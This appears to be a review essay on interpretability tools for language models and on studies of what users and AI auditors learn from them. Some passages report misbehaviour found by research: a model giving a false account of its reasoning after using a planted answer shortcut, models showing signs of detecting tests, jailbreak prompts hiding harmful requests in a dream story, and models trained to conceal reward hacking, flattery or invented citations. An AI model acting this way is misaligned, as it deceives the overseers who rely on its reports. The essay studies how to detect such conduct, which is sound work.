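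The descriptions' claims about the general theme were right more often than their claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and repeated claims in the descriptions, and use other methods to confirm anything important.

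A user can catch an invented quotation by looking at the prompt, but can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way. Anthropic reports that the verbalizer's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark and on less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The low rate on ordinary conversations shows that the verbalizer doesn't just mention tests everywhere. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same difference would appear if the activation encoded only that a prompt looked artificial or had a benchmark's formatting, without any belief about being tested.

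Their main objection is that reconstruction rewards a text for identifying an activation, which it can do without describing the activation correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related method by Chalnev, in which the text was enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirmed that the round trip works, "not that the descriptions are good". Ten independent yes-or-no facts can single out one item in 1,000, so a description could be wrong about most things and still identify the right activation.

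### Does the text add anything to the prompt?

A verbalizer trained on summaries of the input might just learn to restate the input. Users would then learn nothing they couldn't get by reading the prompt or giving it to another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably do well on all of their quantitative tests.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a verbalizer's answers reflect the activations and not just the prompt. The researchers applied a verbalizer trained on the original model to models that had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. When three fine-tuned copies of one model received exactly the same text, the verbalizer gave three different answers. The prompt can't account for the differences, so they must come from the activations.

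*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for information that a model has but doesn't state. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, guessed a blogger's age group, the period of a book excerpt or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed more accurately from four to eight descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

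This might mean that Qwen computes a good guess internally but doesn't use it when asked. Or the verbalizer may be doing some of the guessing, since it is a copy of Qwen with extra training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also distinguishes what the monitored model computed from what the verbalizer computed while reading it, and cites results where descriptions drew on the verbalizer's own processing. An auditor might not care where a correct guess came from, but a user who wants to know why the model gave an answer would.

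So the text can contain information that isn't in the prompt, at least in models altered to hide something. It is much less clear how often this happens in an ordinary chat.

Neuronpedia hosts these autoencoders for two models, Gemma-3-27B-it and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A user can edit their own message or the model's reply, for instance changing "cat" to "dog", and read the new description. This is a convenient way to test whether a claim in the description depends on a particular word. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn users about made-up content and ask for benchmarks that are hard to game. By default, researchers can send the site's API 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, for a maximum of 1,920 tokens an hour. One reason for such limits is the compute required, because a verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

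### Predictive Concept Decoders

Transluce's successor to Monitor's labelled list lets users ask questions about a model's activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Monitor uses. An encoder reads the residual stream at layer 15 and keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trainable add-on, takes those concepts and a question and writes an answer. The encoder does not receive the question, and the decoder gets information about the conversation only through the selected concepts, not from the original activations.

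For the main training step, the researchers cut web text into 48-token passages. Llama read the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed its activations on the middle 16, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. This needs no labels, because the last 16 tokens are the right answers. After 72 million tokens, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status.

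Huang and colleagues then used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the trick hid the request in a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful request 50 percent of the time, compared with less than 30 percent for the other methods. On a more complicated trick, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when it received the full activations instead of the short list. The short list makes an answer traceable, so on that task a user would have to choose between a better answer and one they can check.

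In another test, Llama received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked afterwards, it usually claimed to have used clever mathematics, while the decoder tended to mention the shortcut. This is useful for catching a model's false account of itself, but the shortcut was in the prompt, so anyone who read the conversation would also have known about it.

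The better test of whether the answers go beyond the prompt added a direction for a concept, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activations. The message was only "Hi.", so the text could not have revealed the concept. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than Llama did when asked about its own thoughts.

No one seems to have published how often these decoders invent details. Huang and colleagues instead check surprising answers against the labels of the active concepts, which come from Choi and colleagues' pipeline. When they asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself as it refused harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label about legal or formal contexts.

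I would be more convinced by this if the label didn't begin with "tokens like '.'".

The concept may be active on full stops as much as on text about law, and the researchers don't report how often it is active when Llama answers harmless requests.

Huang and colleagues also returned to the 9.8 and 9.11 error. When they asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90 percent of cases. They take this as agreement with Monitor's result. The agreement is loose, because the neurons that had the most effect in Monitor's test had labels about Bible verses. Comparisons that Llama gets right would be a useful control, since date concepts might be just as active on those.

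### Commercial tools

Goodfire no longer supports its Llama steering demo, but it applied the same idea to pictures in 2025. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes Paint With Ember, a tool that lets users paint concepts onto a canvas and sets the matching activations in the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The model divides an image into 256 patches, and an SAE with 10,240 features describes each patch. Hundreds of features may be active in one image, so the tool groups them into a handful of larger units, such as "galloping horse" and "grassy field".

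Monitor's AI linter groups neurons with similar labels, while Goodfire's method groups features that are active in the same parts of an image. A model names Goodfire's groups only after they are formed, so a wrong label can't put a feature in the wrong group. Painting with a "cat head" group produced a cat's head, but painting with only its strongest feature produced a strange creature, which suggests that the group's weaker features matter. Monitor could also group neurons by joint activation, but it would need many conversations to do so, whereas a single image supplies 256 patches.

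Goodfire admits that some of its labels and icons mislead, especially for features that mark a position such as a corner of the image. These mistakes probably do less harm in a painting tool, because the user sees the result immediately and can undo it. This account comes from Goodfire itself, which gives examples but does not measure how often an edit works.

Guide Labs, another start-up, believes interpretability should come from training, not from a separate tool applied later. Its Clarity is a chat interface for Steerling-8B, a model the company trained with concepts built in. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), written by two Guide Labs employees, describes a panel that shows the concepts behind each chunk of a reply and the training passages that most resemble that chunk. Users can search for a concept, amplify or suppress it, and compare the new reply with the old one. Access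 was by invitation when Clarity launched in June 2026.

Plant and Guo call Clarity "the first inherently interpretable AI platform", and their evidence is a few examples. In one, the model described a computer scientist in male terms, and suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. Contrary to their claim, this doesn't give more confidence in using the chatbot to support hiring, because a change in one description tells us little about how the model would rank applicants, and Anthropic found that steering a feature for gender bias could change age bias even more. Also, a training passage that resembles a reply may not have caused it.

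If the concepts are part of how Steerling computes its answers, Clarity would avoid the mismatch between a model and a separate network that imitates it. It could still have poor concept names and off-target effects. Someone outside the company would have to test for both.

### The tools side by side

| Tool | What it displays | What a user can change | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Labelled neurons and named clusters | Neuron activations, on chosen tokens | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
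| Neuronpedia's feature pages and steering | Strongest passages, promoted tokens and labels | Strength of a feature or custom direction | About 40 |
| Circuit graphs | Features linked by influence on one prompt | The prompt; testing a link needs a separate intervention | Several small open models on Neuronpedia |
| Natural Language Autoencoders | Free text for one activation | The user's message and the model's reply | Gemma-3-27B-it and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on Neuronpedia |
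| Predictive Concept Decoders | Answers to questions, with up to 16 active concepts per token | The question | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Paint With Ember | Groups of image features on a canvas | Where and how strongly each group is active | SDXL-Turbo |
| Clarity | Concepts behind each chunk, and similar training passages | Amplify or suppress a concept | Steerling-8B |

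## What do non-specialists learn from these interfaces?

The makers of these tools have mostly tested the tools themselves rather than what people learn from using them. Meng and colleagues report more than a dozen user interviews about Monitor but no controlled study, and none seems to have appeared since. Interviews can show what people like or find confusing, but finding out whether someone who reads a list of clusters ends up with a correct idea of what Llama is doing takes a test and a comparison group. The berry session is also weak evidence about non-specialists, since the commenter on Transluce's founding letter had already tried to debug such errors with SAEs.

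The evidence about beginners therefore comes from other interfaces, most of which are simpler than Monitor. Among them, only ELIA has model-written labels.

### Teaching how a model produces text

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a web page that runs GPT-2 in the browser. A learner types a sentence and follows it from tokens, through attention and the feed-forward layers, to a list of probabilities for the next token. Clicking on a step shows its arithmetic. Sliders change settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely token. Learners can see many internal values but can't change them, and the page doesn't label individual units.

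Cho and colleagues analyzed results from 90 people, recruited online, who wanted to learn about generative AI and said they knew little about it. Each person studied the interactive page, a blog post or a video for up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. Users of the page got 73.3 percent right, or about five of the seven, significantly more than the blog readers and the video watchers (p = 0.021 for both). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give roughly 0.04, so the advantage is probably real but the evidence isn't overwhelming. The researchers also excluded 38 other people for inattention or incomplete participation, which could have left groups that differed in ability.

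The video watchers rated their understanding about as highly as the page's users did, but they scored lower on the quiz. One who gave a rating of four out of five admitted during the quiz to not remembering the details. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand something that they can't later recall. The same could easily happen with Monitor, because a few well-chosen cluster names also make a smooth story. Users' own reports of what they learned are therefore weak evidence.

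A larger study, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), found less learning. It tested interactive articles from Google on four topics: the assumptions built into datasets, diversity, fairness and language models. Some of the 605 participants used an article, others read the same text as a PDF, and the rest read nothing. All of them answered questions about realistic scenarios before and after.

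On the dataset topic, the interactive group's average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67, but the group that read nothing also improved, from 0.46 to 0.58. If practice or easier questions produced that 0.12 rise, the article accounts for only about 0.02 of the interactive group's 0.14 gain. Across all topics, after adjusting for earlier scores, the PDF group scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group, and the group that read nothing scored 0.04 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

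The language-model article let readers hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. Scores on this topic fell somewhat in all three groups. According to Lincroft and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because their behaviour is probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues think the problem may be how the article represented the model. Neither explanation accounts for the fall in scores among people who read nothing. The second test used new questions, which may have been harder. If so, the fall is weak evidence about whether people can learn this subject from an interactive article.

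Zhao and colleagues also report that people who had used an interactive article generally did as well on other topics as on the article's own topic, which they take as a sign of knowledge transfer. On the language-model topic, we would expect the same result if people had learned nothing. The amount of interaction had little or no correlation with improvement.

### Reading and patching a model

Unlike these articles, PatchLens lets a beginner test which internal state produced an answer. It works on models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, which run on remote servers, so the user needs only a browser. It offers two actions, both on a grid with a row for each prompt token and a column for each layer.

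The first action is to click on a cell, which opens a logit lens reading. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary, the cell's list contains the ten most probable tokens according to

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^{\ell})$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The grid shows the top token in each cell, with darker shading for higher probabilities.

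The second action is activation patching. The user writes two prompts that differ as little as possible, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". PatchLens runs both and draws a grid for each. When the user drags a cell from the first grid onto the second, PatchLens runs the Colosseum prompt again with one replacement:

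$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{Colosseum}) \;\leftarrow\; h_j^{\ell}(\text{Eiffel Tower})$$

The layer stays the same, and $i$ and $j$ are the two token positions. The model computes everything after that point as usual, and a third grid shows the result. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, the user drags the layer-20 cell at "Tower" onto the last piece of "Colosseum", and the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

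The cell at "Tower" had "France" as its top word and "Paris" third. A careful user could learn from this that the top word is a rough summary of a state that contains much more.

Patching uses a value from a real run, unlike Monitor's clamps, but it replaces the whole state at one place, so a successful patch doesn't show which part of the state mattered. A patch that changes nothing is even harder to interpret, because the information may be elsewhere in the model, the prompts may be badly chosen, or the tool may have failed. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a beginner can't tell these causes apart.

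### Does patching teach more than watching?

Lincroft and colleagues gave PatchLens to 32 people and Transformer Explainer to 29. None of the 61 had formal training in AI, though 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. After using the tool, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions, including whether a chatbot writes one token at a time and what "99% sure" means in a model's answer.

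| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Objectives where self-rating exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

Transformer Explainer led PatchLens by 1.22 questions on knowledge, but the 95 percent interval for PatchLens minus Transformer Explainer runs from −2.78 to 0.34. Lincroft and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive, since the interval includes zero and the study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. Still, the interval is compatible with Transformer Explainer being almost three questions better, but with PatchLens being only a third of a question better. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that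 changing a model's internals teaches more facts than watching them.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. A quarter of it comes from one question that depended on the word "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in PatchLens's guided lessons. Including six people the researchers had excluded, mostly for irregular survey responses, shrinks the gap to 0.54. But adjusting for two initial differences between the groups widens it slightly, to 1.28, and Transformer Explainer stays ahead in every version of the analysis.

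Random guessing would give about 3.25 correct answers, so both groups did much better than chance. But nobody took the quiz beforehand, and people who use chatbots every week may have known many of the answers already.

### Did PatchLens make people overconfident?

The self-ratings look worrying for PatchLens, because people rated their own understanding higher than their accuracy on six of the nine learning objectives. The comparison depends on how ratings are converted to percentages. Lincroft and colleagues converted each rating $x$ to $(x-1)/4$, so an average of 3.45 becomes 61 percent and 3.30 becomes 58 percent. The PatchLens group answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, slightly below its converted rating, and the Transformer Explainer group answered 67 percent correctly, well above its own.

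Dividing the ratings by 5 instead would give 69 and 66 percent, and the Transformer Explainer group would look almost perfectly calibrated. Lincroft and colleagues describe their conversion as a way of presenting the data and don't claim that a rating of 3 means 50 percent accuracy. Whichever conversion we use, the two groups rated themselves almost equally, so most of the difference in calibration comes from the gap in quiz scores, which is uncertain.

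Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. These ratings were much less useful for telling which objectives a person had understood, partly because fifteen people gave all nine the same rating.

### Writing their own prompts

Users of the two tools differed most in what they tried. PatchLens users ran 211 prompts of their own, while Transformer Explainer users ran 27, and 26 of those only added words to the sentence the page starts with.

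Many of the PatchLens prompts were small experiments, in which the person had some reason to expect a particular result. In one lesson, the user writes that they mentioned their favourite colour earlier and leaves the model to fill it in. The model can't, because it has only the prompt. One participant tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet, and also asked for their mother's name after claiming to have given it the day before. Another wrote that cats are made up of small mice, then began the same sentence about dogs to see whether the model would follow the false pattern.

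But PatchLens encourages people to write prompts more than Transformer Explainer does. PatchLens displays nothing until someone runs a prompt, and each of its lessons suggests that users try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine people explored it without typing anything. So the result is better evidence that people write prompts when a tool encourages them to than that PatchLens made them more curious. Lincroft and colleagues also note that people mostly kept the form of the lesson's question and changed its content.

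A count of prompts also can't show whether people drew the right conclusions. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and didn't think it had ever worked.

### Easier, but harder to operate

PatchLens users reported less mental demand than the other group (Cliff's delta = −0.38). If we pick one person from each group at random, the PatchLens user is 38 percentage points more likely to have given the lower rating than the higher one. The lower demand isn't clearly a benefit, since the other group scored higher on the quiz and a lesson can be easier because it covers less.

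PatchLens and Transformer Explainer both scored below the usual benchmark of 68 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, with PatchLens at 59.1. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10 percent of Transformer Explainer users. Transformer Explainer users more often mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background (45 percent, compared with 9 percent of PatchLens users). These percentages are rough because they come from short written comments, which two researchers often coded differently before discussing them.

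PatchLens introduces hardly any technical terms beyond "token" and next-token prediction, which probably explains most of the difference in complaints about jargon. Beginners would presumably complain about both the interface and the jargon in Monitor, since they have to learn to use its ranked lists, clusters and strengths and also need to know what a neuron is.

### Leaving less sure

Before PatchLens existed, thirteen philosophy students tried the logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who completed it found something potentially interesting. One student looked for gender stereotypes using the list "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

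The student was rightly unsure how to draw firm conclusions from this, because one list can't separate a stereotype about pilots from a general tendency to pair jobs on aircraft. A better test would include other occupations and lists that run from women to men.

Most of the students said that they understood text generation better after the workshop, but those who had been most confident beforehand became less confident that they could explain it. One, who had a background in computer science, wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues think these students were correcting their overconfidence, because they were also making competent observations.

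A drop in students' confidence could plausibly reflect better judgment, since a student who arrived thinking that a chatbot looks up its answers should become less sure of that. However, ratings that start near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again. Without a test of knowledge before and after, we can't tell better judgment from confusion. The students were confused by the model predicting a next token at every position in the prompt, not only at the end, and an unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session.

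In the later study of 61 people, more PatchLens users than Transformer Explainer users raised their ratings of their own ability to explain why a model gave one response and not another. The comparison between the groups was again inconclusive (odds ratio 1.56, interval 0.57 to 4.30).

### High scores without a comparison group

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application for beginners that analyses the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 in three ways. One page shows which words of the prompt influenced the answer, another compares the prompt with known types of task, and a third draws a circuit graph. A second model then takes each chart as input and explains it in ordinary language.

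Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Those with little experience of language models got 95 percent right, those with some experience got 98 percent, and the experts got 100 percent. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped bridge the gap between novices and experts.

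The scores can't support this conclusion. With nine questions, 95 percent means that the average novice missed less than half a question. When nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, a test can't show even large differences in understanding. Easy questions would produce these scores whether or not the explanations helped.

A non-significant correlation is weak evidence that two things are unrelated. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the usual level. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the data are consistent with no relationship and also with a fairly strong advantage for experienced users.

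Most importantly, nobody answered the questions without ELIA or without its written explanations, so the study didn't measure whether there was a gap between novices and experts for the tool to close. A better design would give half the students the same charts without the explanations and use questions that novices often get wrong. If the explanations help close a gap, they should improve novices' scores more than experts' scores.

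Interview participants often relied on the facilitator for context, which may account for some of what they understood. They found the large circuit graph overwhelming and the heatmap of influential words confusing. All of them studied computer science, so the novices among them were probably better prepared than most people who use chatbots.

### A chatbot's guesses about its user

People don't need to know what a residual stream is to understand that a chatbot has inferred they are women. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a display of such inferences for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older chat model from Meta, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Next to the conversation, it shows what the model seems to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and the user can correct it.

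To read these guesses, Chen and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a known attribute. At the end of each one they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and took the residual stream at the last token, a vector $x$ of 5,120 numbers. A probe with weights $\theta$ then gives the probability of one category, such as "female", as

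$$p = \sigma(x \cdot \theta)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On invented conversations that the probes hadn't seen, they were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. To change a guess, the dashboard adds a multiple of a direction, learned by a second set of probes, to the residual stream in ten of the model's layers.

Nineteen people used the system to choose an outfit for a party, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. They tried a plain chat window, and the dashboard with and without controls. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time. This is well below the probes' accuracy on invented conversations, which probably contain stronger hints about the user than real ones do. Over the whole conversation, the dashboard was right 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent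 for women.

Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had such a picture of them or that it was so accurate. Nearly half found responses that they considered biased:

- One man had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to 8 days when he set his socioeconomic status to low.
- Three people got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.
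- A woman asked why the chatbot hadn't suggested hiking when it had her down as a girl.

Participants discovered the shortened trip, which the researchers hadn't expected. But each discovery rests on a single comparison, and the intervention itself may have caused the difference. Pushing the model's state towards "low status" might also shift other things, as the steering experiments with Claude showed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the four attributes were independent. A participant could check by starting a new chat, mentioning a tight budget in passing, and asking for ten days in the Maldives again.

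Better evidence comes from a case where nobody had changed anything. The dashboard wrongly showed one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the dashboard's guess was wrong about the person but matched what the model then did. This suggests that the display does tell people something about the answers they are getting.

The dashboard's effect on users' trust was less encouraging. Ten people linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it guessed their attributes correctly. A correct guess about someone's age doesn't make the travel advice correct, so the dashboard may have given these people a poor reason to trust the chatbot. Others lost trust for a better reason, including a woman who got more useful answers after setting her gender to male on the dashboard.

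Participants liked the dashboard and, on average, rated their wish to see the guesses at 6.11 on a seven-point scale. Five also found the guesses uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Sixteen of the 19 were students or researchers, most came from science or technology, and none took a test of what they had learned. *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a similar display that tracks changes in a chatbot's behaviour during a conversation, such as growing flattery, and reports that it made users' expectations more accurate.

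### What the studies leave out

Of the three things beginners might gain, the evidence is strongest for facts about how models work, but it comes from a tool that doesn't change anything inside the model. PatchLens got people to run experiments, but it's unclear whether they would do so without its prompting. Confidence rose in some cases and fell in others, and it often didn't match what people knew.

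None of these studies had people judge whether a label was accurate or a cluster meaningful, which is a Monitor user's main task. Researchers could test this directly by showing beginners real clusters mixed with clusters whose names had been swapped, and asking which names fit the neurons. If beginners accepted the swapped names as often as the real ones, they would have learned to read the interface but nothing about the model.

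The PatchLens and Transformer Explainer studies quizzed users after a single session and didn't test them again a week later. Users then return to ordinary chat windows, which display none of what they saw. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence about whether lessons on how models work change how people use chatbots. A short lesson on a chatbot's mechanism and limits didn't stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations and made them ignore more of the correct ones, but a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's responses.

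Many non-specialists may not want to learn about a model's internals. Huang and colleagues, who surveyed interfaces to those internals, say that lay users generally prefer to know how confident a model is and what context it is using, so they can decide when to rely on it. Those users would have little reason to open a list of neurons unless it helped them make that decision.

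## Do these interfaces help people predict, audit or control a model?

People usually open a list of neurons for a practical purpose, such as predicting the model's next answer, finding a hidden fault in the model, or getting a better reply. As with learning, the evidence on these uses comes from tools other than Monitor, and the most recent studies use AI agents instead of human users.

### Early studies of prediction

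A good explanation should help a person predict what a model will do with inputs they haven't seen. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five explanation methods do this for two small classifiers, one that judged whether a film review was positive and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. None of the methods used labelled neurons. LIME, for example, lists the words or facts that weighed most in a decision, and Prototype shows a similar example that the classifier has learned to compare inputs against.

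The 32 users were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the classifier's outputs without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The inputs were new in half of the study and edited versions of inputs the users had just read about in the other half. Hase and Bansal picked inputs on which the classifier was right only half the time, so users couldn't predict its outputs just by working out the true answer.

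Before seeing the explanations, users were right about 63 percent of the time on reviews and 71 percent on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points, and Prototype raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. The other 18 comparisons showed no significant change. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to look significant by chance, so these two gains are uncertain. The margins of error were around ten points, so the study could also have missed real gains of several points.

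Users also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision, but these ratings were poor predictors of usefulness. On reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

In one case where an explanation failed, the classifier had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and one method gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. The explanation couldn't help with the edited review because it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet". Similarly, a neuron's label describes text that makes the neuron fire, but not what the model does when the neuron doesn't fire.

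*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and people either saw its workings or didn't. Everyone who had the formula's help saw the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

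People who could see how the two-fact formula worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely than other people did, even though the formula was more accurate than they were. The formula priced the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, much too high, and people who could see how it worked were less likely to correct this mistake.

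The cause was probably too much information. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual layouts, the difference essentially disappeared. A Monitor user has far more to read than eight coefficients, so they might also overlook something obvious in the conversation, though nobody has tested this.

Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which even machine learning practitioners trusted the outputs of interpretability tools too much and applied them beyond what the methods support. Huang and colleagues note that explanations often barely change how much people over-rely on a model. Most of this research concerns older models and explanations of single decisions, so it gives reasons for caution but doesn't settle whether feature labels help people predict what a chatbot will do.

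### Predicting language models from labels

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested labels on modern chat models, with AI agents making the predictions. They collected surprising behaviour from real conversations, edited the prompts, and measured what changed. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

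The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In the comparison condition it had only the conversation. In the others it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the model's activations. For each request, the SAE tool returned the 15 strongest features, with labels, at up to 32 tokens, so the predictor could read up to 2,400 labels per question.

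The labels didn't improve the predictions, and neither did a Natural Language Autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). This held for both models tested, and also when AI models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

The predictors did use the tools. Sometimes a tool revealed something helpful, such as an association that the model had memorised, but output that was misleading or left out what mattered offset these successes. The outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly described that effect in only 0.6 percent of cases. This is what we would expect if Šekrst and Geld are right that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does.

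Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictors change activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. Monitor users can clamp neurons, edit the prompt and see the new answer, so the study provides little evidence about those uses. AI predictors may also get more out of a transcript than people do, in which case labels might help people more than they helped the AI predictors, or mislead them more. There seems to be no published study of people predicting a language model's behaviour from feature labels.

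### When can a tool add anything?

A tool can't improve predictions unless it supplies information that the user doesn't already have. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put a mathematical limit on the gain. Let $D$ be the model's answers so far, $V$ its own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information in brackets, then

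$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much information the tool's output gives about the answer beyond everything else we know. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the tool can add at most ten percentage points. If $I$ is zero, the tool adds nothing, even if its labels look interesting.

Zhong and colleagues then measured real gains using 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, which they trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some explained their decisions correctly, some had no training in explaining them, and some confidently gave a false rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions by each copy and tried to predict 90 more.

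For the copies that explained themselves correctly, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool. For the copies that did not, methods that use gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Labelled SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. These methods mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values, and gave little information about which facts decided the answer.

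This suggests that Monitor's attribution ranking may help with prediction more than its activation ranking does. The evidence is indirect, because the gradients in *Pando* scored facts in the input, while Monitor's gradients score neurons. The autoencoders also came from the original Gemma, so they may have had no features for the new rules.

### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

An auditor looks for unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. Researchers can test auditing by training a model to have a secret and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well with the system that grades it without doing what its developers want. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report this result in *AuditBench*, which introduces a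 larger set of such tests.

The result shows that people can find a planted objective. But with four teams, we can't tell how much of the success came from searching features, how much from reading the model's replies or training data, and how much from the teams' own skill. The exercise is also hard to repeat, since anyone who already knows the objective can't look for it again.

Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditing agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety, and not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

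| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model's prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model's prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

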